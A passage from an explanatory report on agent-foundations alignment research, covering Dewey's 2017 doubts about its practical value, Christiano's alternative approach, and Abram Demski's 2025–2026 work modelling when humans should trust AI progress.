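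Dewey was doubtful in 2017, giving about a 20 per cent chance that mature research of this kind would significantly help people build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for other approaches. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix a real AI system. He preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, an approach based largely on Christiano's work. A harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps that people endorsed.

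One commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code. He added that MIRI would eventually face many of the same problems.

So far, the advisers' doubt about usefulness has held up better than the low opinion of the papers. Today's self-modifying systems are products of deep learning, and Demski and colleagues admit that their theorems are still far from providing significant practical advice. Logical induction has become one of Demski's main tools, which suggests that the reviewers underrated the papers behind it. But its usefulness to other theorists does not show that it will help anyone build a safe system.

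### The research effort in 2026

In late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He thought this was partly because many people expected advanced AI to arrive before the theory was ready. Four people joined his project in the spring of 2025, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors. According to *Understanding Trust project update*, the group still meets weekly, and Demski has funding for 2026 and is seeking more for 2027.

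He now works at an organisation called AFFINE and, according to MATS, has made the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority. He wants a model closer to what happens in the leading AI laboratories. His model has two logical inductors, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other progress by AI. He is looking for the conditions under which one should trust the other, so people's trust in AI is central to his research. He also tries to guess what advice a finished theory would give, so that others can test that advice on current systems.

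The wider field is also small. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, with room for about 35 people. Other researchers approach self-modification from computability theory, statistics or experiments on language models. Neither Moser and colleagues' work on gates (2026) nor Zhang, Wang and colleagues' permission experiments (2026) depends on a solution to the Löbian obstacle.
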